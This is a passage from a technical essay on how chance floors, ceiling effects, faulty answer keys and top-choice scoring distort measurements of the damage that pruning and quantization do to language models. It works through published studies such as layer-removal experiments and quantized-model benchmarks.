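| Yes/no, "yes" right for 62% | 85% to 68% | 62% | 26% |
| Yes/no, passage alone gives 66.7% | 85% to 68% | 66.7% | 7% |

The last two rows use real BoolQ figures. The 66.7% comes from a BERT model, an older kind of language model, that saw only the passages, not the questions. Its developers had trained it on BoolQ, so 62% is the more sensible baseline for a pruned chatbot, but only if the chatbot has drifted towards answering "yes".

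### Noise at the floor

Scores from guessing also vary by chance. With 100 four-option questions, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3, so pure guessing scores between about 17% and 33% in 95 tests out of 100. With 1,000 questions, the range is still 22% to 28%.

Two models at the floor can't be ranked. On 100 questions, two models that are only guessing differ by more than 12 points about one time in twenty. More questions reduce that scatter, but accuracy barely changes with ability near the floor. In the earlier four-option example, a whole unit of ability adds only about 2 points, and it would take more than 3,000 questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Even a statistically significant gap may have nothing to do with ability. The 15-point gap between 61.6% and 46.7% on BoolQ is far too large to be sampling error, yet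 it could come entirely from how often each model answers "yes".

The above-chance decline becomes unstable for the same reason, since it divides by the distance from chance. If an intact model scores 30% on 1,000 four-option questions, its margin over chance is 5 points, give or take 2.8. Even if a 2-point fall were measured exactly, the above-chance decline could be anywhere from 26% to 91%.

Choosing the best of several attempts raises the chance level further. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, the probability that all t do is F(k)^t, which gives the expected best score. On 100 yes/no questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. On 100 four-option questions, it scores about 32%.

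They tried this on six models of about seven billion weights, stored at 4 bits, with up to 200 different prompts for each of 16 tasks. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 cases, but 56 of those did not beat the best random guesser. The same reasoning applies to someone who tries ten pruning settings and reports the best one, unless they retest it on fresh questions.

### The Bangla quantization study

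*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) compares three models with their 8-bit versions on five Bangla benchmarks. It divides each drop in score by the intact model's score, and concludes that reasoning and commonsense are far more fragile under quantization than reading comprehension, as measured by BoolQ-BN, a Bangla version of BoolQ. Nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, because the other two models' scores hardly changed. Here are the GPT-OSS-20B results with the above-chance decline added, using 1/k as the chance level.

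| Benchmark | 1/k | Intact | Quantized | Fall ÷ intact score | Above-chance decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA-BN | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% | 57% | 105% |
| OpenBookQA-BN | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% | 54% | 95% |
| Bangla MMLU | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% | 37% | 114% |
| PIQA-BN | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% | 22% | 102% |
| BoolQ-BN | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% | 6% | 77% |

The order changes, with Bangla MMLU moving from third place to first and OpenBookQA-BN dropping from second to fourth. But the new order is no more informative than the old one, because all five quantized scores are within about one standard error of chance. On this evidence, the quantized model could not do any of the five tasks. The differences in the original percentages mostly reflect how far above chance the intact model started.

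BoolQ-BN stays last, but its 77% is close to meaningless. The intact model scored only 3.9 points above 50%, and with 729 questions the standard error is nearly 1.9 points. The real chance level may also be higher than 50%. Many small models have scored exactly 53% on the same Bangla questions, as they would if they always gave the more common answer and it was correct 53% of the time. In that case, the intact GPT-OSS scored less than one point above a model that never reads the passage. Its comprehension score held steady because it was already close to chance before compression.

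The other two models did have room to fall on BoolQ-BN. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 91.4% to 90.7%, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 85.4%. But both held up almost as well on nearly every other benchmark, so they don't show that comprehension is especially sturdy. Correcting for chance leaves the order of their benchmarks unchanged, but it makes LLaMA's one visible loss look more serious. Its score on Bangla MMLU fell from 35.8% to 33.3%, which is a 7% loss by the original measure and a 23% loss if only the part of the score above chance is counted. With 729 questions, some of that drop may be noise.

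There is also reason to doubt that quantization alone ruined GPT-OSS, since 8-bit storage usually does little damage. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS was the only model they tested in its format, and that nobody has documented the data used to calibrate it. The quantized file's name includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests that someone had trained this version further, so the two models may have differed in more than precision.

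### Partial knowledge

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but models often have partial knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would score 50% on average. So would a model that knows no answers for certain but can always rule out two wrong options. For both models, the correction gives 33% as the share of answers known.

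If each then loses half of what it had, the first can answer a sixth of the questions without guessing and scores 37.5%, a 50% decline in its above-chance score. The second can rule out only one option per question and scores 33.3%, a 67% decline above chance. Partial knowledge can even push a score below chance if it leads a model to choose a plausible wrong answer.

Subtracting chance doesn't straighten the ability-to-score curve either. Since P = c + (u − c)s, where s is the logistic part of the curve, the above-chance decline equals 1 − s_degraded/s_intact. This no longer depends on c or the highest attainable score u, but s is still curved. In the earlier example, one unit of damage lowered the raw scores by 2% on the easy test, 39% on the free-answer test and 16% on the hard test. The above-chance declines are 3%, 39% and 60%. The largest decline is now on the hard test instead of the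 free-answer test, and the decline on the easy test is still very small. Removing the curvature requires another scale, such as the log-odds of s.

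## Recognising a benchmark that is too easy to show damage

Readers tend to be suspicious when a model scores close to chance, but many would take a drop from 99% to 97% as proof that compression did no harm.

### How much damage two points can hide

A model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 97% makes three times as many mistakes. Its odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, fall from 99 to about 32, and its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 3.48. The same loss of 1.12 would take a model from 50% to 24.6%. On a free-answer test with a perfect answer key, log-odds equal a(t − b), so if the two tests are equally steep, both models have lost the same amount of ability. Log-odds show that a small drop in accuracy near the ceiling can reflect a large loss of ability, though they are not the right scale for every comparison.

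The smaller fall is also harder to tell from noise. On 200 questions, a fall from 99% to 97% means 6 wrong answers instead of 2, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. A fall from 50% to 25% on the same number of questions is more than 5 standard errors.

To judge whether an intact model's score is too high to show damage, we can calculate how far it would fall under damage large enough to matter. The table below assumes damage that cuts the odds of a right answer by a third, which would lower a score of 60% to 50%. The last column gives the number of questions at which the fall equals two standard errors, if the intact and damaged models answer separate sets of questions.

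| Intact score | Degraded score | Fall in points | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.0% | 10.0 | 200 |
| 80% | 72.7% | 7.3 | 270 |
| 90% | 85.7% | 4.3 | 460 |
| 95% | 92.7% | 2.3 | 860 |
| 98% | 97.0% | 1.0 | 2,100 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 | 4,100 |

Even with that many questions, a test has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. A benchmark with 500 questions is barely usable when the intact model scores 90%, and nearly useless when it scores 98%. The score at which the ceiling begins depends on the number of questions and on how much damage the tester needs to detect.

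### Wrong answer keys

The table assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If errors in the answer key lower that ceiling to 95%, a fall from 94% to 93% doubles the model's own mistakes. The log-odds of the raw score fall by only 0.16, but ln(P/(u − P)), which uses the true ceiling u = 0.95, falls by 0.70.

Land and Bikel estimated the upper limit separately for each question, as the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the answer key. Of the 19,164 questions they fitted, 12,357 had a limit above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. If a benchmark has a ceiling of 95%, then, it is probably because a few questions are nearly impossible to get "right", not because every question is slightly unreliable. Damage can even raise the score on a question with a wrong key, because a model guessing among four options will match that key a quarter of the time.

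Compression studies often use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several strong models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, about 9% in total. One of the badly written questions changes the number of cattle stalls from ten to twenty partway through. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used labels from the same group and counted 88 invalid questions out of 997, also about 9%.

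A model can still match the answer key on a badly written question, so GSM8K's ceiling can be above 91%. Strong models were already scoring about 95% in early 2025, so they must have matched the key on some of the faulty questions. Both papers also give a rounder figure of 5% for the share of faulty questions, which fits those scores better.

Estimates of the error rate vary more for MMLU. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a rate of about 6.7%, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its own sample with the expert labels from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) and found 9 flawed questions (2.4%) among the 373 that appeared in both. Vendrow and colleagues removed 2 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions. The choice of subjects could explain much of this spread, so it's safer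 to look up the error rate for the subjects tested than to apply one figure to the whole benchmark. Some questions are flawed because file conversion turned fractions into dates, not because of a mistake about the subject.

HellaSwag has similar problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models scored higher on versions of HellaSwag and MMLU with corrected labels. The HellaSwag revision also changed the incorrect answer options, which may account for part of the gain.

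When models score near the ceiling, bad questions can determine which one ranks higher. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was cleaned and second from the top afterwards. Bad questions could also change the order of an intact model and its compressed version if their scores are only a point apart.

Vendrow and colleagues found that bad questions explained more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks, but some failures were real. For example, several leading models read a sentence about someone stirring coffee with a pen, which "got full of ink", and answered that the pen, rather than the coffee, had filled with ink. A small fall in score is much easier to interpret on a cleaned set of questions, where each wrong answer is the model's mistake.

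### Overwritten facts and 4-bit quantization

*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, August 2026) shows how a ceiling can hide damage within a single experiment. It tested how well quantized models keep track of a fact that changes. A prompt might state that Adam's mood is happy, then nervous, then calm, and ask for his mood now. Earlier values interfere with recall of the latest one, so the task gets harder as the number of statements, called the interference level, rises. The level ran from 1 to 96, doubling at each step except the last.

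The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini at 16, 8 and 4 bits, in 69,225 trials. Four attributes had words as values (mood, favourite colour, favourite animal and occupation) and three had numbers (temperature, stock price and page count). Each model answered the same prompts at every precision, so the trials were paired, and a statistical test could use only the trials on which two versions of a model disagreed.

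With words, Qwen scored at least 96% on levels up to 32 at every precision, so testing only those levels would have made 4-bit storage look safe. At level 64, it scored 81.0% at 16 bits and 68.3% at 4 bits. Only the 16-bit version was right on 40 of the 300 trials, and only the 4-bit version was right on 2.

The table gives the scores at the level Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati selected for each model. As a summary score, they calculated the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the level, and the last column shows how much of that area each model lost at 4 bits.

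| Model | Level | Trials | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Loss of summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 300 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 1,200 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 500 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% | 5.2% |

Qwen has the largest fall at a single level but the smallest loss of summary score. The score covers seven levels, and Qwen was near the ceiling at six. The last level, at the end of the curve, gets half the weight of a middle level, or one twelfth of the total, so a 12.7-point fall there lowers the summary score by only about 1.1 points.

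Neither ranking establishes which model is the most fragile. The selected levels range from 8 to 64, and Qwen's result at its selected level depends on mood alone, because its vocabulary had too few suitable words to test the other three attributes beyond level 32. Chance accuracy also differs between levels. Over 99% of the wrong answers were earlier values from the same prompt, so a model that had lost track of the order would presumably pick a listed value at random and be right one time in k at level k. On that assumption, above-chance accuracy fell by 16% for Qwen, 17% for Mistral and 16% for Phi. The three models may have been damaged about equally, each at the level where the task had become hard for it.

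### Choosing the level after seeing the scores

Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati selected the level farthest from both floor and ceiling, where a test is most likely to detect damage. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that they chose it after collecting the data. Someone who has seen the results can choose a level that happens to show a large effect, even without meaning to.

Phi's results show how much the choice of level can matter. The 16-bit model scored 61.8% at level 8 and 37.1% at level 16, almost equally far from 50%. The 4-bit model scored 7.8 points lower at level 8 but only 1.8 points lower at level 16. The mix of attributes also changed slightly, since favourite animal was not available at level 16. But all three models did worse at 4 bits with each of the five random seeds, so the choice of level is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

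They mainly dealt with the problem by fitting one regression to all the levels. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer from the precision, the base-2 logarithm of the level and the product of the two, and allows for differences between models, attributes and seeds. With words, the penalty for 4-bit storage was 0.143 in log-odds at level 1 and grew by 0.046 with each doubling of the level, reaching 0.33 at level 16 and 0.42 at level 64. Mistral's fall of 0.27 at level 16 was close to this trend, while Qwen's fall of 0.68 at level 64 was well above it. This growth in the penalty hardly changed when they let the effect of the level vary between models and attributes.

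The regression avoids the need to choose a level, but the ceiling still affects it. At level 1, where every model was nearly perfect, a difference of less than one point becomes a sizeable difference in log-odds, and Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati warn against treating that part of the result as practically meaningful. The regression also assumes that each doubling changes the log-odds by the same amount. This fits Qwen badly, because Qwen barely declined for five doublings and then dropped sharply.

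### Was the control task too easy?

When the values were numbers, the regression gave the opposite result, with the penalty for 4-bit storage shrinking by 0.053 with each doubling. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati concluded that 4-bit quantization specifically weakens a model's resistance to confusing words of similar meaning. If the models were near the ceiling on the numbers, however, the lack of damage there would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

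A ceiling could be hiding damage in Qwen, whose score on numbers stayed above 90% through most of the range. Mistral and Phi declined much more steeply, and the average over the three models fell to between 65% and 70% at the highest levels. At levels 32 to 96, on the three-token numbers that made up most of the trials, the models averaged 69.4% at 16 bits and 71.2% at 4 bits, which is too far below 100% for a ceiling to explain why the 4-bit score was no lower.

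The averages hide differences between the models, though. Mistral's summary score on numbers fell by 2.6% at 4 bits, about half its loss on words. Phi's rose by 4.0% while its score on words fell, and opposite changes can't be an artefact of scale. But at 8 bits, which should be gentler, Phi lost 5.5% on numbers and only 3.5% on words. So Qwen's control was too easy, Mistral lost less on its control than on words but still lost some, and the case for damage specific to words depends heavily on Phi, whose results are erratic.

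### One robot controller on two benchmarks

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Predict Before You Deploy*, quantized robot controllers built on video-generating networks and measured how often the robot completed its task. Storing the weights of one controller, Cosmos Policy, with 3 bits lowered its success rate from 98.38% to 97.87% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and from 67.03% to 61.61% on RoboCasa-24, another set. The fall on RoboCasa-24 is more than ten times as large in percentage points (5.42 against 0.51), but the two falls are similar in log-odds (0.24 against 0.28).

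This agreement doesn't establish that the damage was equal. The tasks differed, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the checkpoint, the particular trained version of the controller. They also caution that the settings they compare represent the robot's actions in different ways. In addition, the log-odds are sensitive to tiny errors when scores are this close to 100%. If each LIBERO score came from 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points, larger than the fall.

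Their other results show a similar pattern. Of the 33 combinations of controller, benchmark and quantization method, 19 lost at most one point. These included 17 of the 25 combinations in which the intact controller scored 89.6% or more, but only 2 of the 8 in which it scored 67.0% or 82.7%. High baselines may well have made quantization look safer than it was, although the controllers and tasks also varied.

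Serious damage still shows up on an easy benchmark. Another controller, Fast-WAM, fell from 95.55% to 90.15% on LIBERO at 3 bits. Cosmos fell to 20.05% in a single run with a coarser 3-bit method, in which more weights shared each rounding scale. A large fall from a high baseline is therefore good evidence of harm, but the amount of harm is uncertain when the fall is small.

### Memory tests that healthy people find too easy

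Clinical psychologists have the same problem when they compare patients with healthy people. In the N-back task, a person sees a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the item N places earlier. *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia* reports results from 42 undergraduates, 25 other people without schizophrenia, 33 outpatients and 17 inpatients. Most versions of the task were suitably difficult for the impaired patients but too easy for everyone else, so the test measured patients more precisely than healthy people.

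In a simulation, tasks made up mainly of 1-back and 2-back items shrank the measured gap between healthy people and patients by as much as half. The gap was measured as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The healthy people correspond to the intact model: when a test is too easy to measure their full ability, it understates how much the patients have lost. The figure of one half does not apply to compressed models, because d depends on the spread between people, which has no role in comparing a single model before and after compression.

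### Significance and equivalence tests at a ceiling

Researchers often support a claim of "no damage" with a statistical test. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) simulated how such tests perform when scores bunch up at a limit. They generated two groups of 50 values with a fixed underlying difference, pushed both groups towards a floor, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. Three of the six types of data they used had a ceiling that worked in the same way as the floor, so the results for those three also apply to ceilings.

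As the scores approached the limit, the usual significance tests went from nearly always detecting the difference to hardly ever doing so. They also became worse at finding interactions in two-factor designs. A non-significant fall near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a model is undamaged. Xu and colleagues make this point about their trials on a real robot, where a 3-bit controller picked up and placed a cup in 17 of 20 attempts and the intact controller did so in 19 of 20. The difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 31 percentage points to a gain of 11.

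An equivalence test is meant to solve this problem. The researcher sets a margin, the largest difference that would count as negligible, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Near a limit, however, the measured difference shrinks towards zero and, with some types of data, its confidence interval narrows too. Šimkovic and Träuble found that, for three of the six types, the test then supported "no difference" although the underlying difference had not changed. This error did not occur with counts of right answers out of a fixed number, the type most like benchmark scores, but they attributed that to the margins they had chosen. A Bayesian version of the t-test came to favour "no difference" with all six types.

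Large benchmarks can produce the same error. Suppose a model's score falls from 99.0% to 98.5%, measured on two separate sets of 5,000 questions, and the researcher has decided that any fall under one point is negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the two versions pass the equivalence test. But the same damage would take a model from 60% to 50%, so a margin in percentage points allows far more damage at 99% than at 60%.

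Šimkovic and Träuble avoided the false confidence by fitting a model that matched the process generating the data. Near the limit, the estimated difference stayed correct and its interval widened, as it should when a test provides little information. Converting the scores to log-odds also worked for continuous data, but not for counts.

Šimkovic and Träuble also tested whether a ceiling effect could explain a failed replication. In the original 2008 experiment, people who had read words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. The replication found no such effect, and the original researcher argued that its ratings were too close to the top of the scale. Their simulation of an effect of the original size at the replication's higher ratings showed that the ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden it. Researchers can do the same calculation when a compressed model shows no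 decline on an easy benchmark. They can use the damage measured on a harder benchmark to estimate the drop expected near the ceiling, then check whether the easy benchmark has enough questions to detect it.

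## How cut-offs turn gradual damage into sudden failure

Accuracy often stays almost level as researchers remove more of a model, then drops to chance within a few steps. A steady decline in ability can produce a similar graph if the decline doesn't affect the scores, or the summary of the scores, until it passes a cut-off. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the ability was intact until then.

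### Margins and the top choice

In the earlier question about the atmosphere, the log-likelihood was −1.2 for "nitrogen" and −1.6 for "oxygen", the next most likely answer, so the margin was 0.4. If pruning cuts the margin to 0.1, the software still marks the answer right, but if the margin falls slightly further, to −0.1, the software marks it wrong. Greedy decoding has the same cut-off, because the model always writes the most probable token, however small its lead.

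Margins differ between questions, so a benchmark score falls more smoothly than the mark on any one question. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution, and damage lowers the mean without changing the spread. The score is the share of questions with a positive margin, which is 97.7% when the mean is 2 standard deviations above zero, 84.1% when it is 1 above, and 50% when it is at zero. Lowering the mean by the first standard deviation lowers the score by about 14 points, and lowering it by the second lowers the score by about 34.

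On a four-option test, a model with a mean margin of zero still scores well above chance, because the margin compares the right answer with the most likely of three wrong ones. When a model is only guessing, at least one wrong answer usually has a higher log-likelihood than the right one. If all four log-likelihoods come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three wrong answers averages 0.85 more than the right answer. The mean margin is then −0.85, although the model gets a quarter of the questions right.

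### Answers that need several correct steps

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final number, so a mistake in any step usually means the answer scores zero. If an answer needs n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability r independently of the others, the expected score is rⁿ. With eight steps, a fall in r from 99% to 97% lowers the score from 92% to 78%. When r is close to 1, each percentage-point drop in r lowers the score by about n points.

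The table treats each step as a choice with its own margin and lowers the mean margin evenly.

| Mean margin, in standard deviations | One choice | Eight choices, all right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 25.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.4% |

From the first row to the second, the score falls by 2 points on the single choice and by 16 on the eight-step answer. A researcher who tests knowledge with one choice per question and mathematics with long answers could therefore find that mathematics suffers first, even if every individual choice loses the same margin. The formula only roughly estimates the size of this effect, because real steps are not independent and models sometimes correct their own mistakes. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the related result that pruned models often still pick the right option on questions whose answers they can no longer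 generate.

### Removing up to half of the layers

The best-known example of a sudden drop comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They worked with seven models of 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers, from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n consecutive layers that changed its input least. The measure of change was the angle between the block's input x and its output y at the last token of a text, averaged over many texts:

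d = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (|x||y|))

They deleted the block with the smallest d and connected the layers on either side. Then they retrained the shortened model briefly, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, to repair the join. During retraining they stored the model at 4 bits and trained a small set of added weights, so the retrained models were quantized as well as shortened.

Accuracy on MMLU, the four-option exam benchmark, hardly changed at first, then fell sharply to 25% after 45–55% of the layers were removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. BoolQ followed a similar pattern. In the retrained models, loss on web text rose slowly and evenly, even through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without retraining, the loss jumped at about the same point as the accuracy fell. Gromov and colleagues leave open why retraining smooths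 the loss but not the accuracy. They note that the contrast fits an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that a jump in one kind of metric may not appear in another.

They then tested Llama-2-70B on other tasks. Removing any layers at all lowered its scores on HellaSwag and on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, but its MMLU score stayed level even when it had to write out its reasoning before answering. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

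Scoring could also explain the GSM8K result, since the final answer depends on many steps and a small loss at each one shows immediately. The HellaSwag result is harder to explain this way, because HellaSwag, like MMLU, requires one choice among four. It may contain more questions with small margins, but nobody can tell without knowing the margins. The written-reasoning version of MMLU also started much lower, at about 43% instead of 69%, so it could lose only 18 points before reaching chance, though that is enough to show a serious decline.

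Top-choice scoring alone could not have produced the flat stretch and the cliff if the margins follow a single normal distribution. A score of 69% would put the mean margin at half a standard deviation, where the score falls quickly as the margin shrinks. Losing a further quarter of a standard deviation would lower the score to 60%. A flat stretch at 69% requires two groups of questions, some that the model answers with wide margins and others on which it guesses.

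Suppose the model knows 59% of the answers and guesses the rest. If the mean margin on the known questions falls from 3 standard deviations to 2, the total score falls only from 69% to 68%. At a mean margin of 1 the score is 60%, and at 0 it is 40%. Scoring could therefore hide the first part of the decline. But for the score to drop from its plateau to chance within a few layers, the mean margin has to fall by two or three standard deviations over those layers. Either the damage accelerates, or each of those layers matters much more than the ones removed before.

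### The case for a structural failure

Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse is real. They measured what they call the decision margin at every layer by feeding the layer's output directly into the model's final output stage, skipping the remaining layers. For each question, they took the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities and subtracted the score of the highest-scoring wrong option from that of the right one. They then averaged the results over questions.

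In the intact Llama3-8B, the average margin stayed negative until about layer 18 of 32 and then jumped above zero. The jump came at layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and at layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers call the layers before the jump the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. They then removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer that changed its input least, and measured again after each removal. As long as they removed layers from the decisive phase, the jump still occurred. When the removals reached far enough into the silent phase, the average margin stayed negative through the last layer and accuracy collapsed. They conclude that the shortened model has too few layers to form a decision.

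Several results support this account. In the silent phase, random noise badly damaged the margin even when it was small relative to a layer's activity, while larger amounts did little harm in the decisive phase. Fine-tuning partly restored the jump in Llama3-8B with 12 of its 32 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14 removed. Across models and tasks, the collapse tended to come earlier when the jump came later (a correlation of −0.96), but that figure is based on only three models.

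Their most informative tests removed a single layer. Llama3-8B scored 47.4% on HellaSwag without layer 17, compared with 68.5% without layer 16 and 71.9% without layer 19. The share of layers removed is therefore a poor measure of damage. Layer 17 was also the twelfth layer removed when they pruned this model step by step, and they class the model with 12 layers missing as collapsed. Losing that one layer may explain much of the sudden drop.

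The model without layer 17 still scored 80.6% on PIQA and 81.2% on BoolQ, about the same as or better than the models without layer 16 or 19. Both tests have two options, and both scores had plenty of room to fall. Layer 17 therefore seems to contribute something the model needs for these four-option tests, rather than being necessary for it to choose between answers at all.

### Did the margin fall gradually?

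An appendix to the study partly answers this. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the margin at the last layer kept decreasing as the removals went on, and eventually stayed negative. The models were therefore getting worse before their accuracy collapsed, as they would if top-choice scoring hid part of the decline. But the decreases may not have been equal, and Shi and colleagues give the margins only as curves, so the size of the last few decreases before the collapse remains uncertain.

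Their dividing line at zero is also less meaningful than it looks. On a four-option test, a guessing model has a negative average margin because the correct option has to outscore three wrong ones, and an average can be negative while many individual margins are positive. When they removed layers 17 and 18 together, the margin fell below zero, but the model still answered 55.0% of ARC-Challenge questions and 68.0% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Removing a layer from the silent phase also didn't always cause a collapse. The fourth layer they removed from Qwen3-4B was layer 2, close to the input, and they list the resulting model as not collapsed.

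Their other measure, option frequency, is the share of answers that fall on each option. In the early layers of an intact model, nearly all the answers fall on one option. In later layers, they spread out until each option's share roughly matches its share in the answer key. Heavily pruned models never reach that stage, which is why some keep picking one option.

Giving the same answer to every question also seems to explain some odd scores in a comparison with other pruning methods, in which every Llama3-8B model was fine-tuned after pruning. Of the rival methods' nine BoolQ scores, two are 62.17%, the score for always answering "yes", and one is 37.83%, the score for always answering "no". On Winogrande, four of the nine scores are 49.57% and another is 50.43%. These two values add up to 100%, as the scores for always choosing the first option and always choosing the second would.

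Having too few layers cannot explain all of these cases. With one method, MKA, the model scored 37.83% on BoolQ after losing 12.5% of its layers but 86.15% after losing 21.9%. Fine-tuning probably pushed the less heavily pruned model towards giving the same answer to every question.

A better test would follow the same questions through every removal and record the whole distribution of last-layer margins. From the first few removals, a researcher could estimate how fast the margins shrink and forecast when they will turn negative. If accuracy collapses about when forecast, the cut-off in the scoring accounts for the sudden drop. If it collapses much earlier, the damage itself has accelerated. Because deleting whole layers may do damage in large jumps, it would also help to fade a layer out by multiplying what it adds to its input by a factor lowered gradually from 1 to 0.

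Brief retraining gives a third kind of evidence. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last. Without retraining, MMLU accuracy quickly dropped to near chance, but after retraining it was almost as high as with the more careful rule. Retraining on a few hundred million tokens of web text can hardly have taught the model MMLU's 57 subjects again, so the knowledge must have survived while the score was at the floor.

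The existing results suggest that scoring hides some early damage but does not explain all of the sudden drop. Loss on text has no top-choice cut-off, yet it also jumped in models that were not retrained. The retrained models are harder to judge. Their loss rose smoothly, but it is an average over every token, and most tokens in a web page don't require the knowledge MMLU tests. The retraining also used the same kind of text as the loss measurement, so the models could have recovered their general fluency and still suddenly lost whatever MMLU requires.

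### A 5% limit on the loss

Researchers can also apply a cut-off after scoring, when they decide how large a decline counts as harm. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared the recall of facts from training with in-context learning, which is the use of information or examples given in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT. They counted an ability as preserved if the average accuracy of four models fell by no more than 5% of its original value. By that rule, fact recall was preserved with up to about 30% of the weights removed, and in-context learning with up to 60–70% removed.

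| Task | Chance level | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | about 0 | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | about 0 | 40% |
| TriviaQA, passage with the answer | about 0 | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, passage with the answer | about 0 | 60% |
| DisentQA, passage contradicting the known fact | about 0 | 70% |
| Linear rule, two labels | 50% | 60% |
| Small neural network, two labels | 50% | 60% |
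| Decision tree, four labels | 25% | 70% |

In the last three tasks, the prompt contains 32 labelled lists of four whole numbers, followed by one unlabelled list. A hidden rule, drawn at random for each prompt, determines the labels. According to the 2024 conference version, every label is equally likely to be correct, which gives chance levels of 50% and 25%. In the other tasks, the model must write the answer, so guessing scores close to zero.

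A 5% limit on the decline in raw score is much more lenient when guessing accounts for most of the score. A model that starts at 60% on a two-label task can fall to 57%, which loses 3 of its 10 points above chance, or 30%. The permitted loss of above-chance score is 18% for a model that starts at 70% and 55% for one that starts at 55%. On the four-label task, it is 11% for a model that starts at 45%. A model that starts below 52.6% on a two-label task can exceed the limit only by dropping below chance.

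Jin and colleagues published these scores only as graphs, so readers cannot recompute the limits exactly. The graphs place the linear-rule scores at roughly 70% or lower, so these models could lose about a sixth of their above-chance score, and often more, and still count as unharmed under the rule. Limiting the loss to 5% of the above-chance score would put the limits at lower sparsity, unless the curves are completely flat up to that point. But the experiment could hardly measure such a limit, because a model at 60% would be allowed to fall by only half a point, while the standard error of one model's score on 2,048 prompts is about 1.1 points.

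Jin and colleagues considered whether the classification tasks were too easy, and made the linear rule harder by using lists of eight numbers instead of four. The limit then rose from 60% to 80% sparsity. At 80%, these models were badly damaged, with perplexities between 35 and 60, compared with 6 to 12 before pruning. It would be strange for an ability to survive more damage on a harder version of the task, but a floor effect can easily explain the result. Making the task harder reduces the ceiling effect, but it also starts the score closer to chance, which leaves it less room to fall. With sixteen numbers, even the intact models were close to chance, and Jin and colleagues drew no conclusion from that version.

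### The task with contradicting passages

The floor does not refute the whole claim, because DisentQA has no guessing floor of this kind. Each of its passages gives a made-up answer that conflicts with the real one, and the model has to write the made-up answer. Average accuracy stayed within the 5% limit up to 70% sparsity. A model that copies a random name from the passage will sometimes be right, but such guesses cannot account for much of the score on 7,700 free-form questions.

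The result may still overstate how much of their reading ability the models kept. On this task, the right answer is made up, and its strongest rival is often the fact that the model remembers. If pruning weakens that memory, the right answer's margin can hold steady or grow even if the model reads somewhat less well. Pruning raised OPT-30B's accuracy on the task by 9.7%. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues suggest that pruning may strengthen the prompt's effect on the model's answers, but they don't test this.

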